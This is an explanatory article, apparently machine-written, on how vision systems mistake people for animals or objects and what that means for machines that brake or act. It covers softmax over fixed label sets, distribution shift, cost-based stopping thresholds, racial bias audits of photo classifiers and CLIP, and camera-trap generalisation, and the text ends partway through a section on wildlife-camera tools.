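# How vision systems confuse people and animals, and what this means for machines that act near people

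## How a machine decides that something is a person

A computer vision system is software that identifies what is in front of a camera, often using readings from other sensors as well as the camera's images. Phone makers use these systems to sort photographs, ecologists to count wildlife, and car and robot makers to decide when a machine should brake. The systems sometimes label people as animals, animals as people, or people as things, and sometimes they fail to detect a person at all. A wrong label in a photo album insults or annoys someone, but the same mistake in a machine that moves or cuts can determine whether the machine stops.

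A machine may fail to detect a person, detect the person but label them as something else, or get both right and then take the wrong action. Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the others, so it helps to know how detection, labeling and action fit together.

### From sensor to action

Suppose a car is driving through a wood at dusk, and someone is crouching on the verge to tie a shoelace. In the classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as a pipeline of separate modules, the camera image passes through several stages before the car brakes.

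The first step is detection, which in the strict sense only marks where something seems to be in the image, usually with a box. Classification then assigns the thing in the box to a category, such as person, deer or car, though many detectors do both in one pass. Tracking links the box in one frame to the box in the next, which builds a history of the thing's positions and so gives its speed and heading. A prediction module uses that history to forecast where the thing will be over the next several seconds. The label can matter a good deal here, because deer and people on a verge tend to do different things. A planner then chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

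Mistakes early in this chain carry over into later stages. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining cameras with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), notes that modular systems still have no practical way to stop errors from building up between stages while running in real time. The modules also tend to pass each other only a compact description, such as position and velocity. If the classifier passes on only the label "deer", the planner cannot account for the fact that the shape also looked a little like a person.

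Some companies have dropped the separate stages. Tesla's 2024 driving software replaced them with a single neural network that runs from camera input to the car's controls, and Nebot and Berrio Perez think this "end-to-end" approach is becoming the dominant commercial strategy. But Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that still represents objects explicitly, then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo is defending its own product, but it is right that engineers have a harder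 time finding out whether a car took a person for a deer when no stage outputs a label.

### Scores, probabilities and the fixed label set

Inside a typical classifier, a neural network turns the patch of image into one raw score per category. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

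P(category k) = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all categories

Suppose the shape on the verge scores 3.1 for deer, 0.4 for person and 0 for "nothing", a background category that many detectors include. The exponentials are 22.2, 1.49 and 1, which add up to 24.7. Dividing each exponential by this total gives 0.90 for deer, 0.06 for person and 0.04 for nothing.

The division makes the probabilities of the categories on the list, called the fixed label set, add up to 1. If the list has no category for the thing in the picture, the network still divides all the probability among the listed categories and picks the one with the highest score. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a network that labels a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. The score can mislead too, because softmax measures how likely one known category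 is relative to the other known ones (*Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition*, 2021). A score of 0.90 for deer therefore means that the thing looks far more like a deer than like a person or an empty verge, but it may still not look much like a deer.

A vision system could decline to name a strange object if it gave every category a low probability, but Bendale and Boult found that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Ten years later, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) were still working on the same problem in *Known Meets Unknown*. They describe models that give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown things that resemble known ones.

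Newer systems still choose from a list. A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together, and its user can type in any category names, but the model then picks whichever of those names is closest to the picture. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six such classifiers on 50,000 images, once with the right name on the list and once with it removed. They then set a confidence cut-off low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers. Of the answers that passed, only 46 to 58% were correct, depending on the model. Keeping every answer would have given 38 to 44%, so the confidence scores helped only a little. Adding more names to the list made the results worse, because the models had more wrong names to choose from. Those models are old by now and current ones may well do better, but even a stronger model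 that picks the nearest name from a finite list has to pick one when the right name is missing.

A detector can also label part of an image as background, which means it reports no object there. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) reports that open-vocabulary detectors tend to misname unfamiliar objects that look like known categories and to ignore objects that look like none of them. A person in an odd posture or under a large costume could plausibly be misnamed or ignored. The difference matters for a machine about to move, because it would still detect a misnamed person as an object but would miss an ignored one entirely.

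### Four errors and how to count them

A hiker in a brown coat bends down on a trail, and a wildlife camera files the picture under "deer". That is a person-to-animal error. A big dog rears up against the front door and the doorbell announces a visitor: an animal-to-person error. A man in a dark coat sits hunched beside some rubbish bags, and a street camera labels him as another bag, so a person has become an object. Finally, a woman in dark clothes crosses an unlit road and the car's software reports an empty road. She is a missed person. (All four examples are invented.)

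In the first three cases, the system detects something. A machine that stops for any obstacle in its way would stop for the hiker, whatever label it gave him. The system doesn't detect the woman on the road at all, so later stages have nothing to process.

A confusion matrix counts such errors by comparing what was in each image with what the system reported. This one uses made-up counts for 1,000 images, each containing at most one thing.

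| System's report | Person there | Animal there | Object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 84 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Animal | 5 | 80 | 6 | 9 |
| Object | 3 | 6 | 172 | 15 |
| No detection | 8 | 10 | 20 | 570 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 | 600 |

The four errors are the 5 people reported as animals, the 4 animals reported as people, the 3 people reported as objects and the 8 people in the "no detection" row. The miss rate is the number of people missed divided by the number of people present, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. The false-alarm rate is the number of empty images in which the system reported something divided by the total number of empty images, here 30 (6 + 9 + 15) out of 600, or 5%.

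Published rates need careful reading because researchers define errors differently. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) counts an object as found only if both the box and the category match. By that definition, a person with the wrong label is also a miss, which doubles the miss rate in the table to 16%. The paper also reports false alarms per image, which comes to 0.03 for the table and looks much smaller than 5%.

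### When the world differs from the training data

Error rates come from a particular set of test images and hold for images like those. Write X for the image and Y for the true category. The training data follow some joint distribution P_train(X, Y), which says how often each kind of picture turns up with each category, and the pictures the machine meets in use follow another, P_use(X, Y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

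P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), uses this definition, which is very broad. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that nobody can train a robust classifier without assuming something about how the two distributions relate. For example, if someone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, every picture would look exactly as before. In practice, people work with narrower kinds of shift.

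The appearance of pictures can change while the right answer for any given picture stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift. Formally, P(X), the distribution of pictures, changes, but P(Y | X), the probability of each category given the picture, does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is trained on dogs sitting in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Covariate shift also occurs whenever someone moves a wildlife camera to a new site.

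The frequency of the categories can also change while each category looks the same as before. In this case, called label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to adjust a probability when the base rate changes. In terms of odds, the correction is a single multiplication. Suppose people make up 1% of the cases in the training data, and the classifier gives a shape at the roadside a 6% chance of being a person. If the same camera is moved to a campsite where people make up 10% of cases, the odds of a person before seeing any picture rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. The odds for the same picture rise by the same factor, from 0.064 to 0.70, so the probability rises from 6% to 41%. Without the correction, the classifier would still report 6%.

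Last, the world can contain categories that the training data lacked. Tamang and colleagues imagine a classifier for cats and dogs that meets a fox. Here the fixed label set does its damage, since "cat" and "dog" are both wrong and the classifier will give one of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), another survey, holds that the model should make no prediction in such a case, which is easier to state than to build. (That survey calls new categories "semantic (label) shift", so the phrase "label shift" can mean two different things in this literature.)

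### Why the car should stop for a probable deer

The camera on the forest road gives probabilities of 0.90 for a deer, 0.06 for a person and 0.04 for nothing. "Deer" is the sensible answer for sorting photographs, but a decision about braking also has to account for how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a needless stop has a penalty of 1, failing to stop for a person has a penalty of 1,000, and the other outcomes have none. Elkan's rule is to multiply each penalty by its probability, add up the results for each possible action, and take the action with the lowest total.

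- Stop: 0.94 × 1 = 0.94
- Drive on: 0.06 × 1,000 = 60

The expected loss from stopping is more than sixty times smaller than from not stopping. For any probability p of a person, stopping has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × 1 is smaller than p × 1,000, which means p is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This rule applies even though the system ranked "deer" as the most likely label. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Taylor and colleagues arrive at the same formula for deciding which of a detector's boxes to keep. Their setting λ is the number of false alarms a user will accept to avoid one miss, and the system keeps a box when its probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 1,000 gives the same 1/1,001 threshold as the stopping rule.

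The rule works only if the 0.06 is an accurate probability. A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on how detectors perform in new surroundings, reports that calibration often breaks under distribution shift, making detectors overconfident or underconfident to degrees that vary by category, and that it is hard to repair without labelled data from the new place. The stopping rule also depends on very low probabilities, which are hard to check. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 images a person probability of 0.001 each, about one of them should contain a person. Telling 0.001 from 0.003 with any confidence takes thousands of labelled examples like these, and a detector that is well calibrated at 0.8 may never have been tested on them.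 The rule also does not help with a missed person, since without a detection there may be no probability to compare with the threshold.

It also assumes that people have agreed on the costs. The figure of 1,000 is a judgement about how bad a death or an injury is compared with a delay, and it cannot be derived from camera images. The example assigns no cost to hitting the deer, which is unrealistic. Elkan allows costs to differ from case to case, and for a car they surely do, since an abrupt stop is more dangerous in fast traffic than on an empty lane.

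The fear of false alarms comes from low thresholds. With a threshold of 0.001, the car should also stop when the chance of a person is 0.002, and even with perfect calibration, 499 of every 500 such stops would be needless. Passengers would not tolerate that for long, and a driver following close behind might not be able to stop in time. Taylor and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for all kinds of objects, not only people. They used clear-day driving images to set the threshold of an unmodified standard detector. At night it missed 28 to 36% of objects. Lowering the threshold until it missed no more than 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A false box in one frame does not necessarily cause a stop, since tracking can discard boxes that vanish in the next frame, but dozens per image is a lot to discard. The work is a preprint, and part of the planned study has not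 yet been run.

When a needless stop risks a rear-end collision, its penalty in the calculation should be higher than 1. With a penalty of 50, the threshold rises to about 0.048 and the car still stops for the shape on the verge. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is about 0.09 and the car drives on.

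## Photo classifiers that put people in animal categories

At the end of June 2015, software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorillas". The app, which Google had released a month earlier, sorted photographs by content so that people could search for dogs or beaches without tagging anything themselves. This person-to-animal error did not cause any machine to move or brake. The harm was a serious insult, since racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries.

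### How Google and others responded

Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and one of its engineers promised that the app would stop applying the gorilla label to groups of images while the company worked on longer-term fixes. More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. Searches for pandas and poodles worked well, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. The app could still find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, as well as capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking the four words.

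The New York Times repeated the exercise with 44 images in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). By then, searches for baboons and orangutans failed too. A Google spokesman said the app no longer labelled anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app behaved much the same way, though it found a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape by reading the text on it. Both apps could find lemurs. The test was tiny, but it was enough to reveal a block because both apps easily found most other animals.

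The reporters also tried Google Lens, a tool that identifies what is in a photograph. It did not label a gorilla, but it returned similar-looking pictures of other gorillas. So Google's software could apparently recognize gorillas, and the company was withholding the label. With the label blocked, nobody outside the company can find out by using the app whether the software still confuses Black people with gorillas.

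Google has since changed the product. *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024) announced a search feature based on Gemini models, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported that users would get a switch to restore the classic search. Both press tests came before these changes, so they don't show how the newer search treats people or apes.

Facebook had a similar failure with video. In September 2021 it apologised after people who had watched a newspaper's video of Black men received an automated prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. Facebook immediately switched off the feature that produced the prompt.

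### Darkening a cartoon character's skin

These incidents show that the error happened, but they don't isolate the effect of skin colour, because photographs of different people also differ in many other ways. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, ran a test that comes closer to isolating it. A Berlin lawyer had told the group that his iPhone was filing some pictures of Black people under "Tier", the German for "animal". Kayser-Bril describes the test in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. The group took one of these pictures, a drawing of cartoon characters, and altered it slightly. The iPhone filed both versions under "People", but it also filed the version with darker skin under "Animals". Google Vision, an image-labelling service, added "Mammals" to the darker version only. When the group tried other cartoon characters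 on Google Vision, adding a dark overlay to the skin usually changed the label from human to animal.

Because almost everything else in the drawing stayed the same, the darker skin very likely changed the label. But these are drawings, and the article gives no count of them, so "most cases" can't be turned into an error rate. A white colleague reported that her iPhone had labelled her children as animals, so the error was not limited to people with dark skin. The first drawing got both a person label and an animal label, which would have been safe with a machine that reacted to any sign of a person, but possibly not with one that reacted to any sign of an animal.

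### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) is the main source for error rates. It reports OpenAI's audit of CLIP, a vision-language model the company released in 2021. In the audit, CLIP classified 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age. CLIP could choose from 14 ordinary labels, one for men and one for women in each of seven racial categories. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Every image showed a person, so any of the seven added labels was a mistake or an insult.

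CLIP put 4.9% of the images in a non-human category (confidence interval 4.6 to 5.4%). The rate varied widely by race.

| FairFace category | Non-human labels | Crime-related labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The interval for Black faces runs from 12.6 to 16.4%, well above those for every other group. Age mattered about as much as race. CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14% of people aged 0 to 20, the highest rate of any age range. If the Black people in the sample were younger than the rest, age would account for some of the racial gap, which these figures alone can't rule out. Crime labels, by contrast, went most often to White and Indian faces, and to 16.5% of male images and 9.8% of female ones.

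### Adding the word "child"

The researchers then added the label "child" and reran the test on the same network, this time counting animal and crime labels together. Among children aged 3 to 9, the share given one of these labels fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. Among those aged 10 to 19, it halved from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, it hardly changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

CLIP turns the picture and each label into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the picture matches each label using cosine similarity. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup in which the classifier multiplies each similarity by 100 before applying softmax. A difference of only 0.01 in similarity therefore changes the odds between two labels by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

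Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a toddler has a similarity of 0.20 with "animal" and 0.19 with the closest adult label, and that the other labels score too low to matter. "Animal" gets 73% of the probability and the adult label 27%. Adding the label "child", with a similarity of 0.24, gives "child" about 98% and reduces "animal" to about 2%. But "animal" is still 2.7 times as probable as the adult label. The new label outscores the wrong one without changing how the network compares the toddler with an animal.

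A person-to-animal error rate depends on both the model and its list of labels, so a developer who changes the list should measure the rate again. A list that describes people only as men and women has no suitable label for a baby, and "child" is a fairly poor description of a seventeen-year-old, which may be why the older group improved less. Agarwal and colleagues point out that anyone can define a category for CLIP and the model will return some result, so the people making these lists may not realize that they are affecting the error rate.

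### Does the error persist in newer models?

*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) criticised OpenAI's tests for covering only a few tasks and datasets. Birhane and colleagues repeated the experiment on 14 openly available CLIP-type models, using standardised photographs of 597 people. Everyone had a neutral expression, wore the same grey T-shirt and was evenly lit. The list had the seven offensive labels and one harmless label, "human being".

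Models trained on 400 million image-text pairs rarely gave people animal labels, and models trained on 2 billion pairs did so slightly less often. But in the largest type of network tested, the share of Black men labelled as criminals rose from 12% to 77% with the larger training set, and the share of Latino men rose from 2% to 71%. A count of animal labels alone would have missed this increase. In the smaller networks, the criminal label became less common for both groups as the data grew, though one of these networks still gave it to 80% of Black men.

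The wording of the harmless label probably matters a lot. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested OpenAI's own CLIP on the same face collection, and the model gave nearly 87% of the faces one of the seven offensive labels, most often "suspicious person". The rates were far lower in OpenAI's audit, where the harmless labels named a race and a sex. The two tests also used different photographs, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. But people seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", the harmless label in the 2023 test, and a model that learned from captions may match those words weakly to any face. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the results.

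All these audits tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how a vision-language model from 2026 would behave. *AnimalFarm* (2026) is more recent, but it studies how systems generate and detect hateful images in which animal characters stand in for people, not whether they label photographed people as animals. It suggests that detectors miss some of these images because they rely on human features. Many current models also describe pictures in free text, so a test that forces a choice among eight labels would poorly measure how they behave in use. I would expect clear, front-facing portraits of adults to cause few animal errors now, but I would not assume the same for children, bad light or odd angles without a test.

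### Searching for the people a classifier gets wrong

A classifier can have good average accuracy but perform poorly on a small group of people, and testers may have no photographs of that group. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PromptAttack, a method that uses an image generator to create pictures of people who fit a written description and then checks how a classifier labels them.

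The researchers described people by age, gender, region of origin, hair and background, with options that allow 12,150 combinations. They picked 1,371 of these so that every combination of values for any three attributes appears at least once. Stable Diffusion generated 16 pictures for each description, or about 22,000 in total. The researchers ran the pictures through two classifiers and ranked the descriptions by the median probability of "ape", since one or two botched pictures don't distort a median.

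The classifiers correctly labeled most groups as human. The first classifier did worst on pictures described as an old African man with long hair, giving them a median "ape" probability of 0.44. In a larger sample of 1,000 pictures, the misclassification rate for descriptions like this one reached 25%. At the other end of the ranking, the median for a young Hispanic person with blond hair in a desert was below 0.0003. The ten worst-ranked descriptions were all of old people, and seven were of Africans.

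The second classifier, a larger network of the same design, had different weaknesses. Eight of its ten worst descriptions were of Arab women, most of them young, and none was of an African. A developer who tested only for the famous 2015 error could have missed this pattern.

The same paper shows why it helps to vary several attributes at once. One classifier recognised generated pictures of minivans when the researchers changed only one attribute, such as the colour, weather, size or background. But when they asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, the classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures as snowploughs.

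The 25% is not the error rate to expect in daily use, because the researchers compared only two of the classifiers' roughly 21,000 category scores, "homo" and "ape". In normal use, a third category might have scored higher than both. Metzen and colleagues note that the generated pictures of old African men with long hair looked rather alike and didn't represent the whole group, so the fault probably affects a narrower set of faces than the description implies. A generator can also draw something that isn't clearly a person, and its mistake is then counted as the classifier's. If the generator can't draw some group of people, the search can't find the errors that affect them.

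The researchers checked the minivan result against 16 real photographs that matched the description, and the classifiers mistook between 6 and 8 of them for snowploughs. The result for people rests on generated pictures. It has some indirect support, because the second classifier had no African group among its ten worst. If the generated pictures had simply looked like apes, that classifier should have misclassified them too. I'd use a search like this to decide which real photographs to collect, and then measure the error rate on those.

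### What causes the error

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had not put enough photographs of Black people in its training data, which is the usual explanation. They also said that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Their account is credible, but nobody outside Google could check it. A shortage of data would explain why a network is unsure about dark-skinned faces, but not, by itself, why it labels them "gorilla" rather than, say, "statue".

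The two classifiers in the generated-picture test were trained on the same image collection but mislabelled different groups. The mix of training photographs therefore can't be the only factor in who gets mislabelled, though it could still make some groups much more vulnerable than others.

A second possible cause is poor exposure. A camera that sets its brightness for a light background can leave so little detail in a dark face that the classifier sees mostly an outline. Consistent with this, the evenly lit portraits produced almost no animal labels. But that study also used different models and labels from OpenAI's audit, and posed adults are easy to classify. The cartoons are evidence against exposure as the cause, because darker skin changed the label even though no camera was involved. However, an overlay can also hide detail in a drawing, so low contrast may have affected the labels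 of both photos and cartoons.

The label set accounts for much of the error on photos of young children, because adding one word removed most of it. It's a weaker explanation for the racial gap, because the list in OpenAI's audit included labels for Black men and Black women, and CLIP still assigned other labels to Black adults unusually often.

The captions are another possible cause, because CLIP learned from internet text, some of it racist, and could have learned to associate ape words with Black faces. I find this plausible, but the evidence is mixed. If racist captions were the main cause, I would expect Black people to get the crime labels most often too. Black and Latino faces did get "criminal" most often in Birhane and colleagues' tests, but White and Indian faces got the crime labels most often in OpenAI's audit. The later study kept each network's design fixed and changed the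 training set, which is good evidence that the data affect the crime labels. But the larger set had more of everything, not just racist captions, and using it changed the results for large and small networks in opposite directions.

Researchers could run better experiments by brightening and darkening the same real photographs, retraining one network on a balanced set of faces, or retraining it without the offensive captions, and counting the animal labels each time. Outsiders can do only the first of these with Google's and Apple's systems. Kayser-Bril concludes that no one can identify the precise causes in those systems without an independent audit, which seems right.

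### Is deleting the label a remedy?

I think Google's decision was defensible for a photo album. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while" because people seldom need to find a gorilla and the harm from a mistake is large. She added that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will happen to somebody. Blocking a word stops it from appearing, which no realistic amount of retraining can guarantee.

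Removing the label "gorilla" from a photo classifier doesn't necessarily stop it from calling a person an animal, because the next most probable label may also be an animal. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a person a probability of 0.5 for gorilla, 0.3 for person and 0.2 for bear. If the developer removes "gorilla" and rescales the rest, "person" becomes the most probable label, at 0.6. But if the original figures were 0.2 for person and 0.3 for bear, the most probable label would be "bear", at 0.6. Removing the label also leaves real gorillas without a correct one, and the classifier may now label some of them as people.

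A photo app can also abstain by returning no label, which does little harm in an album. A moving machine can't abstain in this way, because carrying on is also an action. Suppose a car's software detects a person on the road but labels them "gorilla", and a filter suppresses the label as too risky to show. If the planner ignores unlabeled objects, the car will act as if it had never detected the person. If the planner stops for any solid object, it would have stopped for a "gorilla" too, so the label didn't need to be suppressed.

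Google tried a milder remedy after a different error. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch showed that Google Vision labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", but labelled it a "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. According to Kayser-Bril, Google kept the "gun" label but now shows it only when the software is highly certain.

A machine could treat "animal" the same way and act on that label only when the probability of a person is extremely low. The generated-picture test gives a rough idea of the effect. It used only two labels, so the worst group's median "ape" probability of 0.44 leaves 0.56 for a human. A machine that stops whenever the probability of a person exceeds about 0.001, as in the earlier braking example, would therefore stop for the typical picture even in that group. A machine that acts on the most likely label would treat a person as an ape in up to a quarter of the pictures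 from some groups. The low threshold would still cause needless stops, and it wouldn't help when the system fails to detect a person at all, an error that may also vary with age and skin tone.

Testing before release has caught this kind of error at least once. According to a person who was at Google at the time, years after the Photos incident the company found in internal tests that its Nest security camera was mistaking some Black people for animals, and it rushed out a fix before customers had the product. Removing the "animal" label would have been a poor fix, because telling people from passing animals is a large part of what such a camera is for.

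## Wildlife and home-security cameras in unfamiliar places

Vanessa Soderstrom was sweeping her porch in Naples, Florida, in brown sportswear when her Blink security camera mistook her for a brown bear and reported it moving in the yard. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a republished Wall Street Journal story from 2026, collects similar mistakes by cameras that send their owners a written description of events instead of a plain motion alert. Some had tagged people as bears or turkeys, and a Ring camera on Long Island mistook a fat raccoon for a bear.

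Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports the opposite error in Australia, where a user's cameras labelled kangaroos and wallabies as people. The cameras run on Gemini for Home, Google's AI software for household devices. The software did recognise some kangaroos, so it wasn't simply missing the label. It also called cats raccoons, although Australia has no wild raccoons and the user had set the location to Australia. In Britain, a Ring camera labelled a European badger a skunk, according to Digital Camera World's *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife*. The article's writer suspects that the training data are weighted towards American animals.

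All of these reports come from users, and the Australian one rests on one person's Reddit post. People tend to share alerts that mistake them for a bear and ignore the correct ones. Ring told the Journal that more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, but not how many use the AI descriptions, so nobody outside the company can work out an error rate. The reports do show that products on sale in 2026 mistake people for animals and animals for people. Wildlife research is a better source on how often vision systems fail in unfamiliar places, and why, because people have labelled the pictures by hand.

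### Training at some sites and testing at others

A camera trap is a camera that ecologists leave in one spot to take pictures automatically when something passes. The background barely changes between pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used this to measure how much a classifier depends on having seen a place before.

Researchers used pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites. They tested it on pictures taken at the same ten sites on different days, and then on pictures from sites not used in training. Using different days matters because a passing animal often sets off a burst of nearly identical pictures, and the test would be too easy if a burst were split between the training and test data.

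| Pictures | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites. Cropping away most of the background halved the errors at both known and new sites, but the new sites still had more than twice as many errors as the known ones. So the background is only part of the problem. A new site also changes the camera angle, distance and light. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same pictures, lists difficulties including motion blur, dark nights, vegetation blocking the view and animals too close to the lens.

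The classifier needed roughly 20 times as many training pictures of a species to do as well at new sites as at known ones. Detectors also did worse at new sites, but their performance dropped less than that of classifiers. Finding an animal in a new place therefore seems easier than naming it, which is mildly good news for a machine that only needs to stop for whatever is in front of it.

### Results on iWildCam

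The standard larger test is iWildCam, one of ten tasks in the benchmark *WILDS* (2020). *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 129,809 pictures from 243 camera traps. One test set has 8,154 more pictures from the same traps, and the other has 42,791 pictures from 48 other traps. The classifier chooses among 182 labels, including "no animal".

The usual score is macro F1. For each species, precision P is the share of the classifier's answers naming that species that are right, and recall R is the share of pictures of the species that it finds. F1 combines them:

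F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose 99 of 100 pictures show deer and one shows a bobcat. A classifier that labels every picture "deer" is 99% accurate, but its macro F1 is only about 50 out of 100, because its F1 score is nearly 100 for deer and 0 for bobcats.

| Model | Known traps | New traps |
|---|---|---|
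| Baseline in *WILDS* | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Small CLIP model, no camera-trap training | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Small CLIP model, retrained (2026) | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| Large CLIP model, retrained with AutoFT (2024) | 63.5 | 52.0 |

The new camera traps were probably not much harder than the others, since the benchmark's designers randomly assigned a large number of traps to the two groups.

The best score in the table, a record for the benchmark at the time, comes from *AutoFT* (2024). AutoFT automatically searches for the training settings that give the best results on a small set of labelled pictures, here 1,000 from traps outside the training set. On a smaller network, using pictures from the training traps instead lowered the score at new traps from 38.3 to 35.8, so it helps to choose the settings with pictures from places the model hasn't trained on. Network size probably helped more, because a large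 network with ordinary training had already reached 41.4.

The 2026 result comes from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. Its method makes retraining less likely to add visual features that the original network didn't use for a picture. The score of 38.1 is the best in that paper's comparison, but it's about the same as AutoFT's with the same type of network two years earlier. These networks are small by current standards, and the largest models of 2026 might do much better. In both of the better results, the gap between known and new camera traps was still 11.5 points.

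*WILDS* tested three training methods designed to cope with new places, and two of them made results worse. The baseline score at new traps was 31.0. CORAL, which trains a network to represent pictures from different traps in similar ways, raised the score to 32.8. Group DRO, which concentrates on the training trap where the network does worst, lowered it to 23.9. IRM, which looks for features that support the same classifier at every trap, lowered it to 15.1, about half the baseline.

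### What classifiers rely on besides the animal

If a camera trap mostly photographs coyotes beside the same rock, a classifier can learn to treat the rock as evidence of a coyote. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* gives the example of cows, which image-recognition software handles well in a pasture and poorly on a beach. The cropping experiment is better evidence than this example because it compares error rates on the same pictures with and without most of the scenery. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the image the network receives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of background. Pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds would separate the two effects. Reliance on background matters for home cameras because nearly every customer's porch is a new site.

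A classifier may also rely on colour and texture more than on shape. The woman with a broom who was mistaken for a bear wasn't shaped like one, but she was wearing brown. That is one anecdote, and the closest thing to a controlled experiment is AlgorithmWatch's test with darkened cartoon characters, which varied colour but not texture. Testing texture would require filling a person's outline with bear fur and checking which label the classifier gives. Different clues are available at night, because infrared cameras record no ordinary colour. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a collection of infrared night pictures from Japanese farmland, lets researchers vary the region, the camera's placement and the light within one dataset, which earlier collections did not allow.

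Pose is another possible cause. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* includes a bobcat in an awkward pose that the classifier took for a raccoon, but a single picture can't isolate the effect of pose. The earlier experiment with generated minivans is more informative. The classifier handled one unusual attribute but often failed when a rear view was combined with several others. An odd pose may therefore cause few errors unless something else about the picture is odd too. Kangaroos stand upright, and most upright bodies in an American collection of doorbell videos are presumably people. That would explain the Australian errors, but nobody has tested it on Gemini. If it's right, a person on hands and knees could be mistaken for an animal.

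The number of training pictures of each species also matters. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on 47,279 pictures from Canadian parks. At the sites used for training, species with more than 1,000 training pictures had an average recall of 0.971. Species with fewer than 500 averaged 0.750, and their recall varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.329. The best classifier's overall accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training sites to 68.7% at new ones.

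### Do current tools confuse people with animals?

Ecologists now usually process wildlife-camera pictures with two models. MegaDetector, which is free, draws boxes around objects and labels each box as an animal, a person or a vehicle. A second model then identifies the species in the animal boxes. SpeciesNet, Google's version of this two-model system, has more than 2,000 labels, and its developers trained it on over 65 million pictures. When its confidence in a species is low, it gives a broader label such as "bird" or "mammal".

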